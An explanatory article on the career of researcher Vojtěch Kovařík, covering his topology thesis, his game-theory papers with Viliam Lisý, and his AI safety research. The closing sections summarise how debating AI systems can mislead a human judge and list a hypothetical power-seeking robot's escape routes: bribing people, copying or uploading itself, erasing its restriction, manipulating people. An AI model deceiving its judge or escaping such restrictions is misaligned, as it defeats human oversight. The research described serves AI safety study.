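# Vojtěch Kovařík: a career in mathematics, game theory and AI safety

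## Who is Vojtěch Kovařík, and what did he prove as a mathematician?

Vojtěch (Vojta) Kovařík is a Czech researcher who has worked in topology, game theory and AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In Prague, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at Charles University and studied algorithms for games with the computer scientist Viliam Lisý at the Czech Technical University (CTU). On the page of his current project, Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight, he also lists work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, and a postdoc at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). By 2026 he was working in Prague again.

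Kovařík began working on game theory well before he finished his doctorate in mathematics. His first paper on games, *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* by Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, came out in October 2013. According to Charles University, he defended his thesis, *Absolute and non-absolute F-Borel spaces*, almost five years later, on 26 September 2018. In between, he wrote papers on both subjects. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as VojtaKovarik, he gives his original background as mathematics and game theory.

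| Institution | Work | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| CTU | Game theory with Lisý | Documented by papers of October 2013 and September 2015; no start or end date |
| Charles University | Doctorate in mathematical analysis | Documented by papers from July 2016 on and by the defence in September 2018; no start date |
| FHI | Research | No dates on his project page |
| FOCAL at CMU | Postdoctoral research | No dates on his project page |
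| CTU and Charles University | Research on AI oversight | Documented by the project's posts from June 2026 on; no start date |

On 16 October 2018 Charles University also recognised *Absolute and non-absolute F-Borel spaces* as a *rigorózní práce*, a thesis that Czech graduates can submit for a further academic title, though no such title appears in its record. Neither of the university's two records includes a bachelor's or master's degree, and Kovařík lists only the doctorate.

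### Spaces inside larger spaces

The thesis is about how complicated a space is, and whether that depends on the larger space containing it. The open interval (0,1), for example, consists of all the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approaches 0, which is not in the interval. A compact space has, roughly, no such missing points. A compactification of a space X is a compact space that contains X and in which points of X come arbitrarily close to every added point.

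Adding 0 and 1 to the open interval (0,1) gives the closed interval [0,1]. Bending the open interval until its ends almost meet, then closing the gap with a single point, gives a circle. Both are compactifications of the open interval. Topologists call the circle the smaller one because gluing the ends of [0,1] together produces it. Every space in the thesis has a largest compactification, named after Marshall Stone and Eduard Čech, and gluing points of it together in different ways produces all the others.

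The complexity of X in a given compactification is the lowest level at which X appears in a hierarchy of subsets of that compactification. Level 0 consists of the closed sets, those that contain all their limit points. Level 1 consists of the F-sigma sets, which are unions of countably many closed sets. ("Countably many" means that one can list them as first, second, third and so on.) Level 2 consists of the F-sigma-delta sets, which are intersections of countably many F-sigma sets. The levels keep alternating between countable unions and intersections through the whole numbers and then through the countable infinite ordinals, which continue the count past all whole numbers. The F-Borel sets are all the sets that appear at any of these levels.

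The open interval is not closed in [0,1], since it lacks both endpoints, but it is the union of the closed intervals from 1/n to 1 − 1/n, so its complexity there is 1. Its complexity in the circle is also 1. The irrational numbers in [0,1] have complexity 2. Removing a single rational number from [0,1] leaves a countable union of closed sets, and the intersection of these unions over all the rationals is the set of irrationals. A classical theorem of René Baire shows that the complexity of the irrationals is not 1.

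A space has absolute complexity if its level is the same in every compactification. This always holds at levels 0 and 1, because a compact piece stays compact, and therefore closed, in any compactification. At level 2 it can fail when added points are glued together. An F-sigma-delta space is an intersection of F-sigma sets, each of which excludes some of the added points. Suppose one of these sets excludes the point p and another excludes q, but none excludes both. If p and q are glued together, the combined point belongs to every set in the intersection. In *Absolute Fσδ spaces* (2017), Kalenda and Kovařík proved that countably many such gluings cannot raise the level of a level 2 space, so raising it takes uncountably many. Moving to a larger compactification cannot raise the level, because undoing a gluing turns closed sets into closed sets.

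### Frolík's question and Talagrand's counterexample

In the 1960s the topologist Zdeněk Frolík described the spaces that are F-sigma-delta in at least one compactification. He then asked which spaces are F-sigma-delta in every compactification, but he did not know whether any space met the first condition and failed the second. Michel Talagrand found such a space in 1985. It has complexity 2 in one compactification and is not F-Borel in another. Frolík's question about which spaces meet the second condition remained open.

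Kovařík came to the problem through Banach spaces, the often infinite-dimensional vector spaces used in much of modern analysis. Every Banach space has a weak topology, in which two points are close when finitely many linear measurements of them nearly agree. Talagrand had shown that, for a large class of Banach spaces (the weakly compactly generated ones), the space with its weak topology is F-sigma-delta inside one natural larger space, its second dual. In the introduction to his thesis, Kovařík (2018) asks which Banach spaces are F-sigma-delta in some compactification, and which of those are absolutely so. His supervisor, Ondřej Kalenda, also gave him the more concrete task of working out the absolute complexity of Talagrand's examples and finding out which values complexity can take, as Kalenda (2018) describes in his report on the thesis, *Posudek vedoucího doktorandské disertační práce*.

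### The three papers

Kovařík's paper with Kalenda addresses Frolík's question directly. A space is Lindelöf if every collection of open sets that covers it includes countably many that cover it on their own, and hereditarily Lindelöf if every subset of it is Lindelöf. Kalenda and Kovařík proved that a hereditarily Lindelöf space that is F-sigma-delta in one compactification is F-sigma-delta in all of them.

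The proof starts from Frolík's description, which uses covers, collections of pieces that together make up X. A sequence of covers is complete if, roughly, a nested choice of one piece from each can close in only on points of X, never on points added by a compactification. Frolík had shown that a space is F-sigma-delta in some compactification exactly when it has a complete sequence of countable covers by closed pieces. Kalenda and Kovařík showed that if the pieces are F-sigma and do not overlap, the space is F-sigma-delta in every compactification. Without overlaps, an added point can be wrongly included only if it lies at the edge of two disjoint pieces at once. There are countably many pairs of pieces, and one extra F-sigma set for each pair excludes these points.

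In a hereditarily Lindelöf space, one can easily remove the overlaps by going through Frolík's closed pieces in order and subtracting from each whatever the earlier ones cover, because what remains is always F-sigma in such a space. As a corollary, every separable Banach space (one with a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point) is absolutely F-sigma-delta in its weak topology. Jiří Spurný pointed out that the theorem also follows from known results on Borel sets, as Kalenda records, though he still thought the condition on covers interesting for its own sake. It narrows Frolík's problem, since any answer in terms of covers must lie between Frolík's condition and the one without overlaps.

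Kovařík wrote the other two papers alone. In *Absolute F-Borel classes* (2016), Kovařík proves that complexity is absolute at every level for separable metrizable spaces, which have a countable dense set and a topology that comes from a distance. For any compactification of such a space, there is a smaller one whose topology also comes from a distance. In the smaller one, the F-Borel levels agree with the ordinary Borel levels, and Petr Holický and Spurný had already shown that Borel complexity does not vary between compactifications. The space therefore has the same level in the smaller compactification as in the largest one, and so also in the original compactification, which lies between them. Kovařík assembled the proof from known results and had not found the theorem stated anywhere.

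Most of that paper is about Talagrand's construction, which uses sets of integer sequences that he called brooms. The sequences in a broom all share an opening stretch, the handle, and then fork into infinitely many branches. In a broom of higher class, each branch carries a broom of lower class. Talagrand used classes for all the countable ordinals and got a space that leaves the F-Borel hierarchy altogether. He remarked that stopping at an earlier ordinal would give spaces that exceed only a chosen level.

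Talagrand's result gave only a lower bound on the complexity in the worst compactification, and an exact answer also requires an upper bound. Kovařík supplied one, and he writes in his thesis that he knew of no earlier method for doing so. He used a kind of map between trees of sequences, which he called admissible, to show that each new class of broom adds at most one union and one intersection. In the numbering he later adopted, with closed sets at level 0, brooms of class at most m give a space of level at most 2m in every compactification. This matches Talagrand's lower bound for m = 2, 3, 4 and so on. So one space has complexity 2 in one compactification and exactly 4 in its worst, another ranges from 2 to 6, and so on. A similar result holds at the infinite levels.

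This left out the odd levels, where the last operation is a union, and left open which intermediate values such a space takes. Kovařík (2018) dealt with both in *Complexities and Representations of F-Borel Spaces*. For any closed range of levels from 2 upwards, there is a space whose complexity takes every value in that range, and no others, as the compactification varies. For the range 2 to 5, for example, the space has complexity 2 in one compactification, and 3, 4 and 5 in others. The range may even reach a top value that Kovařík reserves for spaces like Talagrand's, which are not F-Borel in some compactification.

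The simplest step in such constructions is to put two spaces side by side. The complexity of the pair is the higher of the two, so adding a space of fixed complexity 3 to one that varies between 2 and 6 keeps the total from falling below 3. To get every value in a range, Kovařík needed a more general way of combining spaces, which he called zoom spaces. He also gave a second proof by studying Talagrand's brooms directly. It is longer, but he thought its methods were more likely to work on spaces not built for the purpose.

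He also conjectured ("weakly", in his word) that the complexities of a space always form a closed range. If that is true, his theorem already covers every possibility. The same paper extends the hereditarily Lindelöf theorem from level 2 to all levels, and he credits the core idea of this extension to Spurný and Holický.

### What stayed open

The corollary on separable spaces was Kovařík's only progress on the Banach space questions that had prompted this work, and he said the lack of further progress was not "due to the lack of trying". He was short of both tools and examples. One can often compute the complexity of a Banach space inside its second dual, because that larger space is explicit and well behaved. The largest compactification is much harder to work with, and an arbitrary compactification may offer nothing to compute with. He knew of only two genuine constructions of spaces with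 non-absolute complexity, both complicated, and could not say whether such spaces are rare or are common but hard to recognise.

Kalenda confirms that the Banach questions remained unsolved, and says the thesis is valuable for its detailed analysis of F-Borel complexity. He adds that Kovařík worked on the two solo papers entirely independently and devised the methods himself.

### Game theory with two coins

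Kovařík's other subject, game theory, starts from much simpler objects. In matching pennies, Anna and Boris each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. If the coins match, Anna wins one crown from Boris; otherwise, he wins one from her. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

A strategy gives a probability for each available action in every situation a player may face. Matching pennies has only one situation, so a strategy is just the probability of showing heads. Suppose Boris shows heads with probability q. Anna's expected winnings are then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 crowns if she shows heads and 1 − 2q if she shows tails. If q is above one half, she should always show heads. But then Boris should always show tails, so Anna should switch to tails, so Boris should switch to heads, and so on. The switching stops only when both players show heads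 half the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each player's expected winnings in it are zero.

Kovařík and Lisý (2015) explain in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees the most a player can secure against the worst possible opponent, even one who knows the strategy beforehand. For example, if Anna really tosses her coin, Boris gains nothing by studying her habits.

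Algorithms usually reach an equilibrium only approximately, and Lisý and colleagues measure the error as the most that either player could gain by changing strategy alone. If Anna shows heads 55 per cent of the time while Boris still randomises evenly, Boris could switch to tails every time and win on average 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 crowns a round, so their pair of strategies is a 0.1-equilibrium.

Anna has to randomise because Boris cannot see her coin when he chooses his own move. If she put her coin down first, in full view, he would win every round. If she put it down first but covered it with her hand, the game would be equivalent to the original, even though the moves would come one after the other. A game in which players do not see everything that has happened is called an imperfect-information game. Poker is the usual example, and Kovařík and Lisý treat games with simultaneous moves as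 the simplest class of them. In chess, both players see the whole board, so neither needs to randomise to play optimally.

An equilibrium guarantees much less outside zero-sum games. If Anna and Boris instead both win a crown when the coins match and both lose one when they differ, the game has three equilibria: both play heads, both play tails, or both toss their coins fairly. The third earns them nothing on average. If Anna plays heads, following the first equilibrium, while Boris plays tails, following the second, they both lose a crown every round.

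## What did he contribute to game theory with Viliam Lisý?

Kovařík and Lisý studied how computers can find near-equilibrium strategies in games where players do not see everything. They started with games in which only the opponent's current move is hidden, then went on to games like poker, where cards stay hidden for many moves. Most of this work is in four papers. Lisý is the first author of the earliest, from 2013, which they wrote with Marc Lanctot of Maastricht University and Branislav Bošanský of CTU. Kovařík is the first author of the other three, and Lisý is the only person who co-wrote all four with him.

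### Searching a game tree when both players move at once

In the card game goofspiel, two players hold identical sets of cards and bid for a series of prize cards. In each round, both players secretly choose a card and reveal it at the same time, and the higher card wins the prize. In games like this, each pair of simultaneous choices leads either to a payoff or to another simultaneous choice. One can solve a small game exactly by calculating the value of the last round and working backward, but a large game has too many positions for this.

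Monte Carlo tree search plays the game against itself many times and learns from the results. Each run has four steps:

1. The program starts at the opening position. Two selection rules, one for each player, choose an action, using only their records of what actions at this position have earned before.
2. The program moves to the resulting position and does the same there, with that position's own pair of rules, until the game ends or it reaches a position it has not yet stored.
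3. It stores the new position and finishes the game from there, usually with random moves.
4. It passes the final payoff back along the path, and the rules at every position on the path add it to their records.

The program outputs the average strategy, which is how often each rule chose each action over all the runs. Programs like this played well in practice, but Lisý and colleagues knew of no proof that they approach an equilibrium. The most popular selection rule, UCB, can fail to approach one even in a game with one round.

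They therefore studied Hannan-consistent rules. A player's average regret is how much more the player would have earned per choice by always taking the best single action. A rule is Hannan consistent if, against any opponent, its average regret is at most zero in the long run, and ε-Hannan consistent if it is at most ε. For example, if Boris shows heads 60 per cent of the time in matching pennies, showing heads every time would win Anna 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 crowns a round, so a Hannan-consistent rule must eventually win her about that much or more. When both players in a one-round zero-sum game use Hannan-consistent rules, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

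The papers test two rules of this kind. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned, and picks actions in proportion to the positive totals. Exp3 estimates the total reward of each action and gives exponentially more weight to higher totals. It learns only the payoff of the action it chose, so it divides that payoff by the action's probability to make up for the runs in which it chose something else. Both rules pick an action at random a small share of the time to explore the whole tree. This random exploration makes them only approximately Hannan consistent.

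### Low regret everywhere, wrong strategy overall

In 2013, Lisý and colleagues proved that the search converges to an approximate equilibrium if each position passes the average of its past results up the tree, instead of only the latest result as in ordinary tree search. They expected the proof to extend to the ordinary version, but Kovařík and Lisý later found a counterexample, which they consider the most surprising part of their paper.

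Suppose Anna first chooses between quitting, which earns her 0, and playing matching pennies, which now earns her 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Playing is worth 1/2 to her, so she should always play. Now suppose the selection rules fall into a pattern that repeats every four runs, in which the coins alternate between a match and a mismatch whenever Anna plays.

| Run | Anna's first choice | What she earned | What playing would have earned |
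|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Quit | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Quit | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Play | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what causes the failure. After the match in run 1, the next result at the coin position is a mismatch. Nothing changes at a position that the program does not visit, so the next result there is still a mismatch in runs 2 and 3, and Anna gets it in run 4. In every run, playing would have earned her exactly what she got, so she has no regret. There is no regret at the coin position either, because each player shows heads half the time and no fixed side would have done better. Yet Anna earns 1/4 on average when she could earn 1/2.

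A fixed pattern is not Hannan consistent, because an opponent could learn to exploit it. Kovařík and Lisý therefore let both players follow the pattern while making random checks on each other. A player who detects a serious deviation switches to a safe rule. These modified rules keep regret low against any opponent, but they stay in the bad pattern when they play each other.

Averaging fixes this. If the coin position returns its average result, these values approach 1/2 whatever the order of the runs, so a Hannan-consistent rule must choose to play almost every time. In the 2013 version, positions higher in the tree took averages of averages. The later version uses the average only to update the rule one level up, and passes the raw payoff towards the root. It is closer to ordinary search and converges faster in tests.

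For the ordinary version, Kovařík and Lisý looked for an extra condition on the rules. In the table, the mismatch counts three times in the last column and the match once, so the weighted average is 1/4, while the plain average of the two results is 1/2. A rule has unbiased payoff observations if the difference between these two averages shrinks to zero in the long run, at every position of every game. They proved that ordinary search converges to an equilibrium if its rule is Hannan consistent, has this property and keeps exploring.

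They also bounded the error for rules that are only ε-Hannan consistent. In a game of at most D rounds, the averaged search ends up within 2D(D + 1)ε of an equilibrium, which is 60ε for five rounds. For ordinary search the bound is (12(2^D − 1) − 8D)ε, or 332ε for five rounds. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the five-round bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.003. The worst example Kovařík and Lisý constructed has an error of only 3Dε, and they suspect no game has a larger one.

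The case for using ordinary search with Exp3 or regret matching rests partly on experiments, because Kovařík and Lisý could not prove that either has unbiased payoff observations. They admit that the definition is impractical to check. In tests on four games, with 50 runs of each algorithm and up to 100 million iterations, the gap between the two averages eventually shrank to zero. In a longer test on goofspiel, the gap remained after a billion iterations for actions that both players chose almost only when exploring, but such actions are too rare to affect the result much.

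The ordinary version did better in comparisons of speed. In 2013, Lisý and colleagues ran both versions on sets of 100 random games, 100 times per game, and the averaged version was slightly slower throughout, with a larger gap in deeper games. They also searched all two-round games with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1/2 or 1, and found none in which averaging did better. Kovařík and Lisý later added goofspiel, the bidding game oshi-zumo and a game called Anti, in which stopping early looks attractive but continuing to the end is better. Both versions came equally close to equilibrium, but in Anti with Exp3 the averaged one could need ten times as many iterations. They recommend using ordinary search in practice and removing the random exploration from the final strategy, which in a one-round game halves the guaranteed error from exploration.

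The counterexample does not apply to another algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), because CFR updates every position in every iteration, including those the players avoid. To measure regret, it weights the payoff at a position by the probability that the opponent's moves and chance would lead there if the player tried to reach it. Versions of CFR that sample only part of the tree divide by small probabilities, which makes their estimates noisy, so tree search remains attractive for games with simultaneous moves. CFR also works when information stays hidden for many moves, and Kovařík's next two papers with Lisý build on it.

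### Who knows what, and when

Since 1953, game theorists have described games like poker as trees called extensive-form games. Each point in the tree is a history, a full record of the moves so far. Wherever a player has to move, the histories that player cannot tell apart form an information set. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019), Kovařík and Lisý argue that this description discards information that modern algorithms need. They wrote the paper with Martin Schmid, Neil Burch and Michael Bowling of DeepMind in Edmonton, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2022.

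Their example is Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Anna and Boris each put one chip in the pot and get one card. Anna can bet one more chip or check, which means passing without a bet. If she checks, Boris can check or bet. A player who faces a bet can call it by matching the chip, or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

When Anna holds the queen, her first information set contains two histories, one in which Boris has the jack and one in which he has the king. The classical tree has no information sets for Boris at this point, because it is not his turn. It groups histories by his card once he has to move, but does not specify whether he looked at it before or after Anna acted. It also cannot record that the bet was public.

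Information is public if all players receive it and it is obvious to each of them that everyone else has it too, like a card placed face up on a table. Once Anna has bet, both players can ignore the histories in which she checked, and an algorithm can treat the rest of the game largely as a separate, smaller game. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) describes DeepStack, which he helped build, as the first program to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker. DeepStack depended on splitting the game this way, but its designers had to take the public information from the rules of poker because the formal model did not contain it.

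A factored-observation stochastic game includes this information from the start. The game is always in some state of the world. The active players choose actions, which determine the next state, possibly with an element of chance. Each player then receives a private observation, and all players receive the same public one. In Kuhn poker, Anna might privately observe a queen and Boris a king, while both publicly observe that the dealer has dealt. Anna's bet is also a public observation.

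One can then look at the same game from several points of view. Anna's view is the sequence of her own actions and observations. The public view is the sequence of public observations alone. In Kuhn poker, the public view has only four decision points: at the start, after a check, after a bet, and after a check followed by a bet. Six deals are possible at each, so the full tree has 24 decision points.

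Kovařík and colleagues prove that unrolling any factored game into a tree of histories gives a classical game with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they saw or did. The resulting game is also timeable, meaning that one can assign a time to every history so that times increase along the tree and all histories in one information set have the same time. Conversely, every classical game with these two properties comes from some factored game. Strictly, the theorem requires each move to take one unit of time, but adding dummy moves achieves this in any timeable game. The conditions exclude little of practical interest, since every game that people play in the real world satisfies them.

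However, several factored games with different public information can produce the same classical tree, so no method can reliably recover the public information from the tree alone. In limit Texas hold'em, the best earlier attempt found five public states along one line of play where one would expect twelve, and the five did not match the rounds of the game. Public information is not lost if the tree also records it, along with what players know when it is not their turn. For such trees, Kovařík and his co-authors prove a similar equivalence, which requires perfect recall and public observations that always reveal that a move has taken place.

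Kovařík, Lisý and their co-authors call their model a minor modification of the partially observable stochastic game, which researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning already used. Merging the public and private observations produces a game of the older type with the same strategies and outcomes. The model lets algorithms split games without special knowledge of each one and makes it easier for the two research communities to exchange results. Schmid used it for most of his doctoral thesis and lists it among his main contributions, so the credit belongs to the groups in both Prague and Edmonton.

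Kovařík also worked on a more specialised model with Karel Horák, Bošanský and Christopher Kiekintveld. Their 2023 paper deals with one-sided partially observable games, in which only one of the two players has full information.

### What a position is worth

A chess program looks some moves ahead, rather than searching to the end of the game, and uses a value function to estimate how good each resulting position is. In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), Kovařík, Dominik Seitz and colleagues set out how to do the same in games where players have private information. Kovařík and Seitz contributed equally to the paper, and its final version appeared in 2023.

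Kuhn poker shows why the chess method does not carry over directly. Suppose Boris holds the queen and Anna has bet. If he folds, he loses one chip. If he calls, he wins two chips if she has the jack and loses two if she has the king. If Anna bets only with the king, he should fold, and his position is worth −1. If she always bets with the jack and the king, the two are equally likely, and calling is worth 0 on average. Boris's card and the bet are the same in both cases, so the value of his position depends on what he can believe about Anna's card, and therefore on her strategy earlier in the game.

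What a player should do can also depend on deals that did not happen. If Anna has the jack and Boris the queen, Anna must allow for Boris having the king. If Boris had the king, he would have to allow for Anna having the queen, and if Anna had the queen, she would have to allow for Boris having the jack. Continuing in this way links all six deals, so how a player should play in one can depend on how likely the others are.

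Public information limits how far such links extend. Kovařík and colleagues prove that computing suitable values at a public state requires only the probabilities with which each player's own choices lead to each of that player's information sets there. They also prove that, in general, less information is not enough. For any two histories linked in this way, there is a continuation of the game in which reducing the probability of one to zero changes the value of the other. A particular game may still require less information.

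The values must also be right in positions that the current strategies avoid. It is not enough to fix both players' strategies above the cut, find an equilibrium of the rest of the game and use its values, though Kovařík and colleagues at first thought it was. In their counterexample, Anna and Boris play matching pennies with a tiny bonus for Anna when both show heads. Anna may then do nothing or hand Boris 1,000 crowns. Handing over the money is always a mistake, but an equilibrium of the second stage can include it in positions that the fixed strategies never reach.

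A depth limit now cuts the game off after the coins. CFR starts with both players choosing evenly, so all four outcomes can occur and the value function is correct for each. The bonus moves Anna to heads, and Boris responds with tails, so Anna loses a crown every round. Switching to tails would win her a crown, but the value function puts this outcome at −999, on the assumption that she would then give away the money, so she stays with heads. To prevent this, the value function must be correct at every point a player could reach by changing only their own strategy. With such a function, depth-limited CFR provably converges to an equilibrium.

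Kovařík and colleagues tested the method on three games small enough that they could measure exactly how much each strategy would lose to a perfect opponent: goofspiel, oshi-zumo and Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker. In their version of goofspiel, players learn only who won each round, not what the other player bid. In oshi-zumo, players bid coins to push a wrestler off the opponent's side of a board, and again only the result is public.

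| Game | Histories | Information sets | Public states at the cut | Random strategies solved for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 56,000 | 5,000 | 9 | 12,000 |
| Oshi-zumo, 8 coins | 20,000 | 1,600 | 17 | 6,000 |
| Leduc hold'em | 61,000 | 4,000 | 87 | 2,000 |

For each game, they generated random strategies for the part above the cut and solved the rest with 1,000 iterations of an improved version of CFR. Each public state at the cut supplied one example, for a total of 102,000 to 174,000 per game. They trained a simple neural network on 90 per cent of the examples and used the rest to check it.

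In all three games, CFR with the network produced strategies that were hard to exploit if and only if the network's values were close to optimal. It did as well as CFR-D, a method that solves the lower part of the game from scratch, although the network had been trained only on random situations. The choice of error measure in training made surprisingly little difference. To test whether the network could generalise, they left one public state out of the training data, and the network still performed well on situations it had not been trained on. These were medium-sized games, and they cite DeepStack and later poker programs as evidence that the approach works in large ones.

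A position can have several equally valid values. For example, if Anna shows heads exactly half the time, every reply by Boris is optimal, but different replies give different values to her heads and her tails. A network that learns from a mixture of valid value functions will tend towards their average, and Kovařík and colleagues could not prove that this average is also valid. They left the question as an open problem, though the issue caused no trouble in their experiments.

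## Why did he turn to AI safety, and what has he argued about AI risk?

Kovařík was working on AI safety by 2019, the year after he defended his doctorate. That year he published a forum post on AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI in which two systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. In November he and Ryan Carey of FHI followed it with a paper on debate, which lists both FHI and CTU as Kovařík's affiliations. The Research Center for Informatics, a Czech state-funded project, partly supported him, and the Leverhulme Trust also funded the work. He does not explain why he changed subject, either in the paper or on his LessWrong profile.

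He kept working on game theory. Two of his papers with Lisý also date from 2019, and he and Carey treat a debate as a game in their paper, which they presented in 2020 at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety. When he announced the paper, Kovařík planned to spend most of the following year visiting organisations that work on such topics. On LessWrong, VojtaKovarik now describes his research as AI alignment, mostly systemic risks, and his posts there include the calls for applications to the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in 2025 and 2026.

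### When the truth wins a debate

One can train an AI system on a vague task by rewarding it for answers that people approve of. In their slides for the workshop, Kovařík and Carey explain that this fails on hard questions because the system also earns rewards for wrong answers whose flaws people cannot see. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy, since a second system gains by pointing out the flaws. But a misleading argument may still be more convincing. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey therefore measured a debate's quality by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

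They worked mainly with a simple model called feature debate:

1. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge knows only how likely each possible list is.
2. The judge asks a question whose answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as how likely a claim is to be true. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
3. The debaters take turns revealing features, up to a fixed number each. Chance decides who starts. They do not lie, on the assumption that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it.
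4. The judge uses the revealed features to update an estimate of the answer, as if they had come up by chance and no debater had selected them.
5. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

Suppose that all three members of a committee voted for a proposal, but the judge considers each member equally likely to have voted yes or no. The judge asks whether the vote was unanimously in favour, so the true answer is 1. If each debater may reveal three facts, the one defending the truth reveals the three votes and wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate always works when a question depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, because either debater can then reveal every relevant fact.

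Suppose that the committee has seven members, who again all voted yes, and each debater may still reveal only three facts. The debater arguing against unanimity can use all three turns to reveal facts unrelated to the vote. The judge then sees three yes votes and puts the chance that the other four members also voted yes at 1/16. The best answer to give in this debate is therefore 1/16, although the true answer is 1. The question is unfair to the debater arguing for unanimity, because revealing a single no vote, had there been one, would have been enough to disprove it.

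On other questions, debate fails whichever answer is true. If the judge asks whether the number of yes votes was odd, knowing six votes still leaves the judge's estimate at one half, because the seventh could make the total odd or even. If the judge instead expects nearly everyone to vote no, each yes vote swings the judge between near certainty that the number is even and near certainty that it is odd, so the last speaker has the advantage. A debater can also stall by raising an apparent problem, such as a missing ballot paper, which the opponent must use a turn to explain.

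Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speaking as a simple check on a debate. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The check can miss failures, as in the seven-member unanimity example, where the order makes no difference but the answer is badly wrong.

Debates work better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as in a list of pros and cons. Each argument multiplies or divides the judge's odds by a fixed amount, and both debaters should use their strongest arguments. Suppose the odds start even, the two arguments in favour multiply them by 8 and by 2, and the two arguments against each divide them by 4. After each side has given its strongest argument, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 67 per cent. After all four arguments they are even again, which is the right answer given all the evidence. If the debaters put their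 strongest arguments first, the judge knows that no later argument will be stronger and can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up.

Knowing in advance how much each feature can change the answer also helps. Kovařík and Carey consider a case in which each feature can change the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature's value. After each side has made 100 arguments, the error is less than a thousandth of the largest change that all the features together could make.

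In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the failures came from the narrow rules of feature debate. Under the original proposal, debaters can make larger claims and challenge each other on them. In the unanimity example, the honest debater could ask the opponent to name a member who voted no, and then reveal only that member's vote. For the odd-or-even question, the debaters could each say whether the first half of the committee cast an odd number of yes votes, then repeat the process within a half on which they disagree. With 1,000 members, they would reach a single vote after ten halvings.

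Kovařík agreed that these particular examples disappear once such challenges are allowed. He had meant them as simple illustrations of general problems, and he expected similar ones under other rules, because a judge can only follow explanations up to a certain length. In the paper, he and Carey had already called larger claims critical to the success of debate and an especially promising direction for future work.

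The same reader saw nothing wrong with a judge who keeps being surprised in a very unlikely world. Kovařík accepted this too, but replied that a judge who starts with mistaken beliefs can swing back and forth in an ordinary world. The reader answered that any method of aligning AI must assume that people supply some correct information. Kovařík and Carey's guarantees rely on much stronger assumptions, namely that the judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them perfectly, and that the debaters play optimally. They list biased judges, bribery, threats and collusion between debaters as problems for later work. In April 2024 Kovařík asked on a forum what AI debate is for.

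### A risk that models may not capture

By early 2024, Kovařík was at FOCAL, asking which models could help settle whether AI might cause human extinction. Experiments are a poor way to find out, because they may require building the systems that would be dangerous. So he worked on theory with Christian van Merwijk, also of FOCAL, and Ida Mattsson, a philosopher at CMU.

In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an AI system told to maximise the number of smiling humans might do best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. The paper defines Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", will lead to human extinction.

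They take no position on whether the law is true. They call this the weak version of the law because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. Someone could accept it and still think AI safe in practice if they believe no real system will ever optimise that hard. A quantitative version would have to estimate how much optimisation is dangerous, and for which goals.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate their method with an example about a rocket. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob replies that it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. However accurate a model is in other ways, it cannot test Bob's argument unless the Moon moves in it. Even then, it might lack something else, such as the Moon's diameter. They apply the same reasoning to a common argument for the law, and derive a condition from each step.

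| Step in the argument | What a model must contain | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Human concepts such as harm, built up from smaller parts | A model with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| A flawed goal gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources | Surroundings that the AI can alter or dismantle | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
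| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | Coast Runners, a game in which the player can only crash a boat |
| A powerful AI can get round restrictions | At least one of four ways to do so | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a power-seeking robot whose makers have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could promise a human a share of its future power in return for help, build a second robot from its own parts, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or manipulate people in a way its makers had never imagined. To represent at least one of these escapes, a model needs other agents that react flexibly, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or effects unknown to the designer.

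Whatever the argument, a model must meet two further requirements. Its designers must have tried to make it reasonably accurate, rather than simply picking it as a metaphor. For a rigorous proof, an outstanding team of experts must also be able to find strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this last one. Some forms of poker do meet it, but they lack most of what the argument describes.

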